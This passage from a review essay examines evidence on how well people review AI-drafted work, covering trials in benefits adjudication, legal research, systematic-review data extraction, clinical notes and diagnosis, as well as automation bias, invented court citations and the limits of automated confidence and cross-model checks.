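The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, which is indistinguishable from zero. It seemed to speed up some easy claims, but on complex ones, editing took up the time saved. Drafts written with the tool contained slightly more questions (4.3 against 3.8), but the quality team did not clearly prefer them. All eight adjudicators nevertheless called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly, though only half thought it saved time.

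The quality team also compared some drafts with the questions that the agency had actually sent when it first handled the claims. Without the control group, these results would have been good evidence for the tool:

| New draft compared with the original questions | New draft preferred | Original preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 54% | 31% |
| Adjudicator in the trial, without the tool | 56% | 26% |

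In the first row, the model appears to improve on current practice, but with only 90 comparisons the improvement could be due to chance. In the second row, adjudicators in the trial improved on current practice by about as much without AI.

Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations for the trial's result. The agency chose the eight adjudicators, who may have been more skilled than average. They worked without the pressure of a backlog, and the trial's software displayed the relevant facts in one place. They may also have taken more care because they knew they were in a study (a Hawthorne effect). If the lack of pressure explains the result, the tool might still help during a surge of claims, when the agency has to rely on hurried or new staff, but the trial did not test this.

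Some evidence suggests that the tool helped weaker adjudicators. Two adjudicators said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and the quality team strongly preferred the drafts they wrote with it. Their drafts were worse than their colleagues' only when they worked without the tool. But these were only two people, and the researchers identified them from what they said about the tool afterwards.

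The adjudicators reviewed the drafts and used only 22% unchanged. The quality team strongly preferred the edited versions to the model's originals, so editing improved the drafts. But the final versions were no better than those written without drafts, and took no less time to produce.

Past practice would have been a misleading baseline in Los Angeles too. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, including six with defects that should have prevented a judgment. Students without the assistant rejected most cases with such defects. If the researchers had compared assisted students only with the court's record, they would have credited the assistant with a large improvement that was mostly due to the training, the checklist and the extra time.

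It isn't clear why the assistant helped in Los Angeles but the tool didn't help in Colorado. The Los Angeles students were beginners who had to find facts in long files, and the assistant showed them where to look. The Colorado adjudicators were experienced and had to decide what to ask, which citations can't settle. The Colorado models were also much weaker.

### Highlights and summaries

An experiment with 206 law students suggests that helping readers find passages may save more time than summarizing the passages. In *Building a better lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave students legal complaints with AI highlighting or AI summaries. Worledge and colleagues report that highlighting reduced the time students needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

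One plausible reason is that a highlight directs the student to the original words, whereas a summary is a separate text to verify. The Los Angeles assistant combines the two by stating a conclusion and showing the passage it is based on. But that trial had no group that saw recommendations without citations, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the citations.

### Data extraction for research reviews

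A systematic review collects all the studies on a question, such as whether a drug works, and combines their results. Reviewers first extract data from each study, including the number of patients, the doses and the outcomes, into a table. Extraction is slow, and people make many mistakes. In the most careful reviews, two people extract the data independently and a third resolves their disagreements.

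*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of time and errors in this section. It compared two ways of extracting data from the same 63 studies, within six reviews that were already under way. One process was entirely human, while in the other a version of Claude from 2023 or 2024 extracted the data and a person verified it. Assessors who did not know which process had produced an answer judged the results, which covered 9,341 data elements.

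| | Model, then human check | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Completeness (sensitivity) | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Share of extracted values that were correct | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Elements with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The process with the model was slightly more accurate and saved a median of 41 minutes per study. For a review of 50 studies, that would be about 34 hours. The researchers had difficulty tracking time consistently, so the exact figure is uncertain.

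Missed items were the most common error both with and without the model. Nearly every value in the finished tables was correct, but more than a tenth of what should have been there was missing or wrong. The process that used the model correctly included about 29 more items per thousand. A likely reason is that the model and the person overlook different things, so each catches some of what the other would miss.

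Both processes may have missed more than these figures show. The preprint *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* describes its comparison standard as "enhanced human data extraction". If the people who prepared that standard also overlooked an item, nobody would have counted it as missing.

Two smaller studies also found that a model saved time, although people still had to check its work. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, extraction with human review took just under 14 minutes per study, including 27 seconds for the model. Extraction by hand took 22 minutes longer. In *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, two participants did better when they corrected a model's extractions than when they worked alone, but a sample of two is too small to show how much others would gain.

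### Trials and tests with newer models

*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. Five infectious-disease specialists in Japan completed forms about English-language papers on mpox, with or without a summary from the model. They took an average of 27.5 minutes with the summary and 34.5 without. After adjustment for differences between people and papers, the saving was 7.9 minutes, but with only 20 completed forms, the trial could not rule out a small loss of time.

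The trial provides little evidence about errors. One specialist judged whether each form conveyed the meaning of the paper and passed all 20, so the measure could not distinguish between the two methods. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each paper, probably less than half of a typical one, so the summary would have missed any outcome reported only near the end. The specialists may have saved some of the time because the summary was in Japanese and the papers were not. The specialists also had to assess each paper and propose a clinical action, and the model did not help with either.

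*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a protocol for a closer replication of Gartlehner and colleagues' study. The replication will compare the two processes on 100 trials in children, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The planned outcomes include completeness but not time. An assessor will check the original trial report only where the two teams' answers differ, so an item that both teams miss will not count as an error.

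Several other studies from 2026 tested newer models but did not time the people checking their output. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had two models extract 384 items from eight studies of repeat knee surgery. Both models were fully correct on 82% of items, and most errors were omissions of small details, such as those about the surgery. The models took about half an hour each for all eight studies and cost $3.22 in total.

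That paper also contains a mistake that a source link would not reveal. Its abstract reports that at least one model was fully correct on 365 items, or 95%, but the categories in its results add up to 339 items, or 88%, as do the totals for the different types of data. Mishra, Vats and Wang repeat the 95% in *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence for Data Extraction in Systematic Literature Reviews*, a summary of seven recent studies. A person checking their figure against the abstract would find that it matches, and would have to add up the numbers in the original paper's results table to discover the mistake.

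Accuracy varies greatly between tasks. Mishra and colleagues found accuracy as low as 37% for some regulatory and clinical trial data. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a health economics case study, reported a mean extraction accuracy of 73%, with about a quarter of the cost figures wrong. Incorrect values were more common than missing ones in that study, so reviewers can't assume that omissions are always the main problem.

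### When the quotation is real but the value is wrong

Some newer tools attach a quotation from the study to each value. In *EviStreams*, Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues (2026) describe one they built for dental guidelines. A reviewer can open any value to see the passage it came from and the page number. The researchers tested the tool with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that the choice of model made little difference.

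The study then examined 1,003 disagreements between the models' answers and published reviews, concentrating on the items with the lowest scores. About two-thirds came from ambiguous definitions, differing conventions, the scoring method or errors in the published reviews, rather than from model errors. A reviewer who changed the models' answers to match the published review in every case could therefore make the table worse.

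Of the genuine model errors, 138 were missing rows or values that the model wrongly marked as not reported. Another 160 were values from the wrong context, such as a different treatment group, time point or set of patients. An exact quotation can still mislead in these cases. If a table gives results for two drugs, the link may lead to a correctly quoted number for the wrong drug. The reviewer has to read the surrounding headings to notice, which takes longer than confirming that the number is there.

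*ReviewPilot* (2026) reports that about 70% of its extractions matched the reference answer and came with at least one excerpt that a program could find in the source paper, compared with 53–56% when using a single prompt. Even then, someone still has to check whether the excerpt supports the extracted value.

Clearer instructions can prevent some errors before anyone reviews the output. Removing the hints, rules and examples from one of Kosuri and colleagues' forms lowered Claude's score on a combined measure of correctness and completeness from 0.72 to 0.25, although the effect was small on most forms. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, found that the models they tested were precise but left out key information, and that customised prompts improved completeness by up to 15%.

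Kosuri and colleagues' tool keeps the traditional arrangement, in which two reviewers can't see each other's answers and a third person resolves disagreements. But both reviewers start from the same model's answers. If the model leaves out a treatment group and neither reviewer looks for it in the study, they will agree and the third person will have nothing to resolve. Two people who started from blank forms would be less likely to both leave it out.

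Omissions can also bias a review's conclusions. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* compared AI extractions with 51,352 data points from completed reviews. Median accuracy was 100% and median completeness was 92%. Completeness was lower for studies with several subgroups, a lot of data or results that were not statistically significant. If reviewers don't add the missing non-significant results, the combined evidence could make a treatment look more effective than it is, even if every number in the table is correct.

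## Whether reviewers notice wrong and missing content

Researchers count the errors that reviewers miss by planting errors in drafts before the review or by auditing the finished documents afterwards. If they plant the errors, they know exactly how many of them reviewers missed, though the setting is artificial. Audits can cover real work, but auditors also miss some errors.

### Four planted errors in replies to patients

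Biro and colleagues planted errors in a study that *npj Digital Medicine* published in 2025 and that PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington edited AI-drafted replies to 18 messages from patients. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

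- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that took a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug

On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the errors. At least 13 of the 20 missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without any edits. So at least a fifth edited each faulty draft but left the error in. A hospital therefore can't treat an edit as proof that the doctor checked the facts. NHS England plans to look for unsafe use in editing patterns, but that would probably not pick up physicians who edit a draft and miss its error.

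Afterwards, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy, 75% called them safe to use and 70% called them accurate. Because 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error, a physician can be right about the drafts in general and still miss the faulty ones.

The study was small and the patients were fictitious. It also had no group that answered the messages without drafts, so we don't know how many physicians would have missed the blood clot or given outdated vaccination advice on their own.

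### Missing content

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the physicians in this study caught omissions about as often as factual errors. They conclude that particular difficulty catching omissions seems to be a problem with AI checkers, not with review in general. However, O'Kane and colleagues conclude from simulation studies of AI-drafted notes that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

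The disagreement may reflect how far the reviewer has to look for the missing information. In Biro and colleagues' study, the patient's message contained textbook signs of ketoacidosis, so a physician who read it had the necessary information, yet only five of the 20 flagged the problem. In a discharge summary, the missing fact could be in any of a dozen notes that the reviewer may never have read. Reviewers therefore probably won't catch omissions much more often than these physicians did. Four errors are also too few to show a modest difference in how often reviewers catch wrong and missing content.

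In legal work, too, missing content is harder to catch than wrong content. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a lawyer can check an invented citation against a database, but can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research. A specialist who knows the leading case will notice that it isn't there, so the paper goes slightly too far in concluding that reviewing the output cannot fulfil the lawyer's duty "even in principle". But lawyers evidently don't always notice missing precedents, since the paper mentions a New York judge who considers it a major problem that AI-generated filings ignore binding decisions of the state's appeal courts.

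Omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in three published audits of AI-drafted clinical notes that Fox and colleagues cite. Physicians also leave things out. Song and colleagues audited the 50 drafts from their emergency department study in Seoul and found six omissions. Six physicians had written notes by hand for the same cases, and 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item as the draft. The researchers infer that the omitted items were not very important.

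Fox and colleagues found many more gaps in human work when they checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and in one of the collections, missing facts accounted for 56% of the discrepancies. These results probably overstate the problem, because AI models did the auditing, no human confirmed their findings, and a concise note can reasonably leave out some of what the patient said.

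An item missing from a draft isn't necessarily a loss, because a handwritten note might have omitted it too. But 15 of the 36 handwritten notes in Seoul included the item, and Song and colleagues don't report whether the physicians who wrote those notes added it when they edited the draft. These physicians had written the item down earlier the same day, so few reviewers could be more likely to notice that it was missing.

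### Reviews that removed most errors

The physicians in Seoul were much better at catching invented content. One of the 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed this, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. This detection rate is far higher than in Biro and colleagues' study, but it rests on a single error in a case that the physicians already knew.

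A larger body of evidence, from before language models, covers notes made with speech recognition. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) is the source of the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% that O'Kane and colleagues cite. The researchers examined 217 notes that physicians at two American healthcare organisations dictated in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared each version with their own careful transcript of the recording.

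| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition only | 63.6% | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 14.7% | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 7.8% | 21 |

Transcriptionists, whose whole job was to correct the text, reduced the number of significant errors by 91% before the physicians saw the notes. The physicians then roughly halved the number that remained. This was still useful, but they were reviewing their own words, unlike people who review a language model's draft.

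In one error that nobody caught, a physician dictated oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours "as needed" for pain, but the signed note left out "as needed". In general, though, physicians were no worse at noticing missing words than extra ones. Missing-word errors fell by 24% at the signing stage and added-word errors by 18%. A missing word often makes a sentence read oddly, but a summary can leave out a diagnosis and still read well.

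Speech-recognition errors are also easier to spot than a language model's. In one note, "initiated on lamotrigine therapy" became "initiated on layman will try therapy", which an attentive reader would reject. A language model would be more likely to name the wrong drug in a fluent sentence. Even so, the two people who marked the speech-recognition errors for the study each missed about 22% of those the other found.

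### When the model's advice is wrong

Other experiments deliberately give professionals wrong advice. Most concern diagnosis, where the physician writes the answer and the model only makes suggestions. These experiments therefore test whether physicians notice a wrong suggestion, but not how well they edit a draft.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that researchers in Pakistan ran from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had all completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received correct recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six patients.

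Physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received wrong recommendations in half of their cases averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (uncertainty range 8 to 20). If correct recommendations helped both groups equally, the errors lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

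The trial's control group received correct advice instead of working alone, so some of the gap reflects that help. Separate evidence indicates that wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below baseline. The review also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Some of the law students in Los Angeles also accepted wrong recommendations.

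Noticing that a model's answer is poor doesn't always help a reviewer reach a better one. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians tried to diagnose a patient, saw a model's response and tried again. When the response was biased, they tended to rate it as neutral or bad, but their second diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse. The size of this effect is very uncertain. A physician who distrusts a suggestion about a rare disease may not know the right answer.

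People also follow bad advice from other people. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice impaired physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. A senior doctor who signs a trainee's summary may therefore be almost as likely to let an error through as one who signs a model's draft. This supports Slaw's argument that a reviewed draft should be compared with the imperfect system it replaces.

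### Earlier evidence from mammography

Researchers knew about this tendency before language models came into use. In the best-known demonstration, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

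| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The exact numbers don't carry over to ordinary practice because, as Sánchez points out, the system was simulated, no patient's care depended on the readings, and real systems are wrong much less often. Diagnostic Imaging adds that nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so the experiment didn't measure how well the radiologists would have done alone.

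An eye-tracking study that Sánchez also describes is more relevant to omissions. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI failed to flag, they found a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers looked at these cases less often and for less time. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately chose an unusually large number of cases that the AI got wrong. But if people also look less closely where a written draft raises no concern, they could be more likely to miss what the draft omits than if they had started from the record.

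### What professionals say about checking

Stoiacovici and colleagues asked regular users of AI at the Romanian hospital whether they had ever come across a clinically relevant error, meaning one that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety. Of the 56 users, 36 had. Those 36 reported checking 74% of outputs line by line, compared with 64% for users who had not come across one.

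Finding an error may have made these users more careful, but it is equally possible that they found errors because they checked more. In the second case, some of the 20 users who had never found an error probably missed one and entered it into the record. The survey can't distinguish these explanations or show whether the 70% that users check is where errors are most likely. Users may concentrate on passages where the model often goes wrong and skim the rest, which could be a sensible use of their time.

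The Romanian users' average trust in the accuracy of the tools' output was 44 on a scale from 0 to 100, much lower than one might expect from the American physicians' survey answers. Yet the Romanian users mainly used the tools for referral letters and discharge summaries, which other clinicians act on. Only about one in five staff members knew of any hospital guidance on AI.

Nobody watched the Romanian users at work, so what they said can't be compared directly with what they did. Biro and colleagues observed how physicians edited the drafts but not how they read them. A physician who sent a faulty draft unedited may have read it carefully and missed the error, or may hardly have read it. These two problems need different remedies, and an employer can't tell which one it needs from the number of missed errors alone.

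### Invented citations in court

Court filings provide evidence from real work, where mistakes can bring penalties. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of decisions in cases where a party relied on AI-invented material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 the total had roughly tripled to 2,184, including 1,492 cases in the United States, according to Vaquill AI.

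People could easily have found most of these errors by looking up the citation. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found that fabricated citations were the most common type, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. So these cases mostly show people skipping a check, whereas the physicians in the simulations may have checked and still missed the error.

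The cases also suggest that the threat of punishment may not be enough to make lawyers check. In *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, a filing in a Mississippi federal court contained one fabricated and three misrepresented authorities. In December 2025 the court disqualified the lawyer, imposed a financial penalty and ordered an audit of all past filings. According to Charlotin's entry, the court identified five other cases in which the same firm or attorney had admitted misusing AI, even though the attorneys had attended training. In a British immigration case a month earlier, one fabricated and four misrepresented authorities led to a referral to the lawyer's professional regulator.

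Courts have also begun to require checking in their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions an American state rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". A rule like this covers invented cases and false quotations, but not precedents the filing omits.

The database can't show what share of AI-assisted filings contain invented citations, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are. Lawyers' use of AI may have grown as fast as the number of cases in the database. The database also includes parties who are not lawyers, and courts may have become better at spotting fabrications. Penalties could therefore be working on most lawyers, with only the exceptions appearing in the database. But it leaves out every error that the opposing side and the judge also missed. Invented cases are probably overrepresented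 because they are easy to prove.

### When errors become rare

As models improve, reviewers see fewer errors but may miss a larger share of those that remain. One reason, according to Lijo, is that a sensible reviewer spends less time on each draft when errors are rare. Reviewers may also notice less in the same amount of time. Medical Economics quotes Biro and colleagues' suggestion that the good quality of most drafts "may have resulted in vigilance decrement", a gradual loss of attention in people watching for something that seldom happens.

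Psychologists have found a related effect in visual search, where people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. That evidence comes mainly from studies of people looking for objects in pictures, so it may not apply fully to reading documents.

A reviewer's suspicions are also less reliable when errors are rare. Suppose a doctor suspects a problem in 70% of faulty drafts and 10% of sound ones. If 200 drafts in a thousand are faulty, the doctor suspects 140 faulty drafts and 80 sound ones, so most suspicions are correct. If only 10 in a thousand are faulty, the doctor suspects 7 faulty drafts and 99 sound ones, so more than nine in ten suspicions are wrong. The doctor is still as good at telling faulty drafts from sound ones, but will learn to ignore these suspicions because they are so often wrong.

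All the experiments with planted errors used error rates far above what a hospital would accept. Errors affected 22% of the drafted replies, 30% of the mammography suggestions in the main test and half of the diagnostic recommendations in the flawed set. If rarity makes errors harder to catch, reviewers in routine use could miss more than the two-thirds of errors missed in the study by Biro and colleagues. However, physicians have a stronger reason to read carefully when the patients are real.

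A good test would give reviewers the same planted errors and vary only the number of sound drafts between them. Lijo's experiment varied the error rate, but its reviewer was an AI model, so it couldn't test whether boredom makes people miss errors.

### Training, warnings, pauses and test errors

Training in AI did not prevent the Pakistani physicians from being misled. As Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced the effect. Knowledge of the subject seems to offer some protection. The most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions, and the physician who left the nonexistent splint in the note had the least experience. If so, organisations that want junior staff to check drafts in place of senior staff would risk missing more errors.

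Warnings about particular cases have had some success. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six patients with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light, derived from three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9).

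The physicians received both kinds of information together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light is more likely to have helped, because a general accuracy figure doesn't indicate which of six recommendations to doubt. But it works only if the other models detect the error. If they make the same mistake, the physician sees a reassuring signal next to a wrong answer.

A forced pause is simpler. The software could disable the signature button for a minute, or ask for the reviewer's own answer before showing the model's. In experiments with lay volunteers on other tasks, such delays and requests have reduced overreliance, although people disliked them. A pause gives a hurried reviewer time to open the sources but doesn't make them do so. Asking for the reviewer's own answer is more promising for catching omissions. A doctor could list the three most important facts about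 a patient's stay before seeing the draft, and would then notice if one was missing. But this takes extra time and can't help a doctor who doesn't know the patient.

Planted test errors could deal with rarity directly. Airport security already uses this method, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. In a hospital, test errors would give reviewers something to find and show how much they miss. They would also allow an estimate of the real errors that escape, by a method that software engineers call error seeding:

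real errors in the drafts ≈ real errors found ÷ share of planted errors found

If reviewers find 60% of the planted errors and 12 real ones, the drafts contained about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 real errors, and reviewers missed about eight. This estimate holds only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. The hospital would also need a reliable way to remove every planted error before a document reaches a patient.

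Omissions are especially hard to plant. Fox and colleagues tried to delete single facts completely from clinical notes, and only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. In most of the others, the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, or the text no longer read naturally. Changing a dose or adding a false symptom is much easier, but a hospital that planted only errors like these would learn very little about whether its reviewers notice missing facts.

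## Whether automated checks can decide what people review

Reviewers miss many errors, and they probably miss a larger share when most of the drafts they read are sound. An automated check could help by flagging the drafts or passages most likely to be wrong, so that reviewers can skim or skip the rest.

### Rules, sources, critics and confidence scores

Fixed rules are the simplest kind of automated check. A program can test whether a dose is within the permitted range, whether a column adds up or whether a quotation appears in the source. But these rules cover only what somebody thought to check. *VERGE* (2026) describes a system that looks for symptoms of early-onset colorectal cancer in clinical notes. For each finding, the system first uses several kinds of text matching to check that the note contains the cited evidence, then tests whether the finding makes clinical sense. A family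 history, for example, counts only if it concerns a blood relative and this type of cancer. The system also doesn't automatically accept a "no" from the model, because the model may have missed something in the note.

Other checks use language models. A program can split a draft into separate claims, find the relevant passages in the source and ask a model whether they support each claim. A second model can also read the whole draft and the source and list any problems. Or several models can do the same task independently, so that people review only the places where the answers differ. *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review* proposes this last method for transcripts of medical conversations.

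A check can also produce a confidence score for each output. The organisation sets two thresholds, and software accepts outputs that score above the higher one, discards those below the lower one and sends the rest to a person. Raising the higher threshold sends more work to people and lets fewer errors through.

### An extraction study with 272 fields

In November 2026, at a health-economics conference in Vienna, Nowak, Borowiack and colleagues presented *Automated Quality Assurance for LLM-Assisted Evidence Extraction in Systematic Reviews*. All four authors work for the company Evidence Prime. Their system uses a language model's confidence to accept, escalate or reject each value the model has extracted from studies, with thresholds that differ by type of field. The researchers tuned the thresholds on one set of data to minimise human effort while aiming for 95% accuracy, then tested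 them once on 272 other fields.

The system accepted 116 values without review, and 95.7% of these were correct. It escalated 154 and rejected 2, which a person would have to enter by hand. Overall accuracy was 98.2%.

No reviewers took part in the test. The researchers calculated effort by counting manual entry of a value as 1 unit, checking a correct value as 0.25, and checking and correcting a wrong one as 1.25. On that scale, the system needed 75.2% less effort than manual extraction, but only 33.2% less than having a person check every field. Checking every field would save about 63% of the manual work, and leaving some fields unchecked adds about 12 percentage points. Most of the saving therefore comes from giving people a draft to check, as Gartlehner and colleagues did.

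The published percentages and effort weights are enough to work out roughly where the model's errors were:

| What happened to the value | Fields | Wrong values from the model | Human effort, in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted without review | 116 | 5 | 0 |
| Escalated to a person | 154 | 27 | 65.5 |
| Rejected, then entered by hand | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 272 | 33 | 67.5 |
| Total if a person checked every field | 272 | 33 | 101 |

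The overall accuracy of 98.2% means that five errors remain in 272 fields. All five are in fields that nobody reviewed, because the design assumes that people correct every error they are shown.

Lijo's break-even calculation can be applied here. Compared with checking every field, the system saves 33.5 units and lets five errors through, or 6.7 units per error. The system is worth using only if letting one wrong value through is less bad than having to enter about seven values by hand. That may be true of a misspelt journal name, but a wrong treatment effect could change the conclusion of the review. Five of the 33.5 units are also a dubious saving, because they come from leaving the five errors uncorrected.

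The sample was small, with 5 errors in 116 accepted fields, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 10%. Following Jarmak's advice to sample what the check lets through would help narrow this range. Checking 20 of the 116 accepted fields at random would take only about 5 units and have a 62% chance of finding at least one of the five errors.

### If reviewers miss errors too

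The result changes if reviewers miss some errors. If they found two-thirds of the wrong values they checked, they would miss 9 of the 27 in the escalated fields, leaving 14 errors in total and an overall accuracy of about 95%. The same reviewers would leave 11 errors if they checked every field. If they found only one-third, as the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study did, they would leave 23 errors with the system and 22 if they checked every field.

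So skipping some fields matters less when reviewers are worse at catching errors. This is a reasonable argument for escalation, especially if reviewers use some of the time they save to check the doubtful fields more carefully. They would also see errors more often, in about 18% of the fields they checked instead of 12%, which might help them stay alert. But the finished table would be much less accurate than the study reported.

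Clinicians can miss many errors even when they are looking for them. *One note in three* (2026), a census of errors in notes by three AI scribes, cites a preprint from a software vendor in which clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of notes. The vendor's automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Some of its extra findings may have been trivial or mistaken, so the gap doesn't directly measure how many errors the clinicians missed.

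### Checks with the same blind spots

A second model seems an obvious way to catch the confident errors that a threshold lets through. How much it helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false statements that two models both accept:

shared error = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

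Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false statements that each model accepts, and r is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false statements and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept only 0.5%. If the weaker model also accepts every false statement that the better model accepts, both accept 5%, and adding the weaker model catches no more false statements.

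Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models. They found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families, using one method of reading the models' judgments from their internal activity. In the example above, these correlations would give shared error rates of about 2.9% and 2.2%. Choosing a checker from another developer would help a little, but both rates are far above the 0.5% expected if errors were independent.

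In the actual tests, the benefit was even less clear. In pairs from different families, both models accepted 8.9% of false statements, compared with 9.8% in pairs from the same family. Under another method of reading the models' judgments, same-family pairs did slightly better. A checker's accuracy mattered at least as much as who made it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models also tend to make more similar errors, so a stronger checker may be less independent.

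Software can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false statement, each model's answers are consistent, so the test misses the error.

Shared errors are a particular problem for confidence thresholds, because the wrong outputs that get through are those the first model was confident about. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this on essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies that people had already graded. They compared two cheap models that return a probability for each possible grade with language models that cost 16 to 357 times as much to run. When one of the cheap models, Jev, was most confidently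 wrong, the language models gave the same wrong grade 96% of the time, compared with about half the time if their errors had been independent. For the other cheap model, they gave the same wrong grade 86.5% of the time.

Rao and Callison-Burch then calculated the effect of keeping the cheap model's confident grades and passing the doubtful ones to a language model. This saved money, but even with the best possible thresholds it was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single model. Grading is partly a matter of taste, so some of these "errors" may be differences between the models' standards and the graders'. The overlap could be smaller for factual questions, such as a date or a dose.

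### Checking clinical text against the record

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that checks hospital summaries against the patient's record. The system splits the summary into short claims, retrieves the most relevant facts from the notes for each claim, and asks a language model whether those facts support the claim, contradict it or don't address it. In one example, it flagged a claim that doctors had intubated a patient for worsening septic shock, because the nursing notes recorded that they had done it for a procedure.

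Checking each claim by hand is slow. Three clinicians judged each of 13,290 statements from 100 patients' summaries, which took 1,618 hours in total, or almost two and a half minutes per judgment. At that rate, one clinician would need more than an hour to check the 30 claims in the example summary.

The system agreed with the clinicians' majority verdict on up to 92.7% of statements, while the highest agreement between individual clinicians was 88.5%. Chung and colleagues suggest that it checks facts better than the average clinician. The comparison somewhat favors the system, because a majority verdict contains fewer slips than one person's and is easier to agree with. Most of the statements were also true. When at least one clinician thought that the record contradicted a statement, agreement between clinicians was only 31% to 34%. Selecting statements this way makes disagreement more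 likely, but these are the statements that a reviewer most needs the check to get right.

The same model, Llama 3.1, wrote the AI summaries, split them into claims and judged the claims. If it misinterpreted a note while writing, it might well make the same mistake while checking. The system also checks only the claims in the summary, so it can't find omissions.

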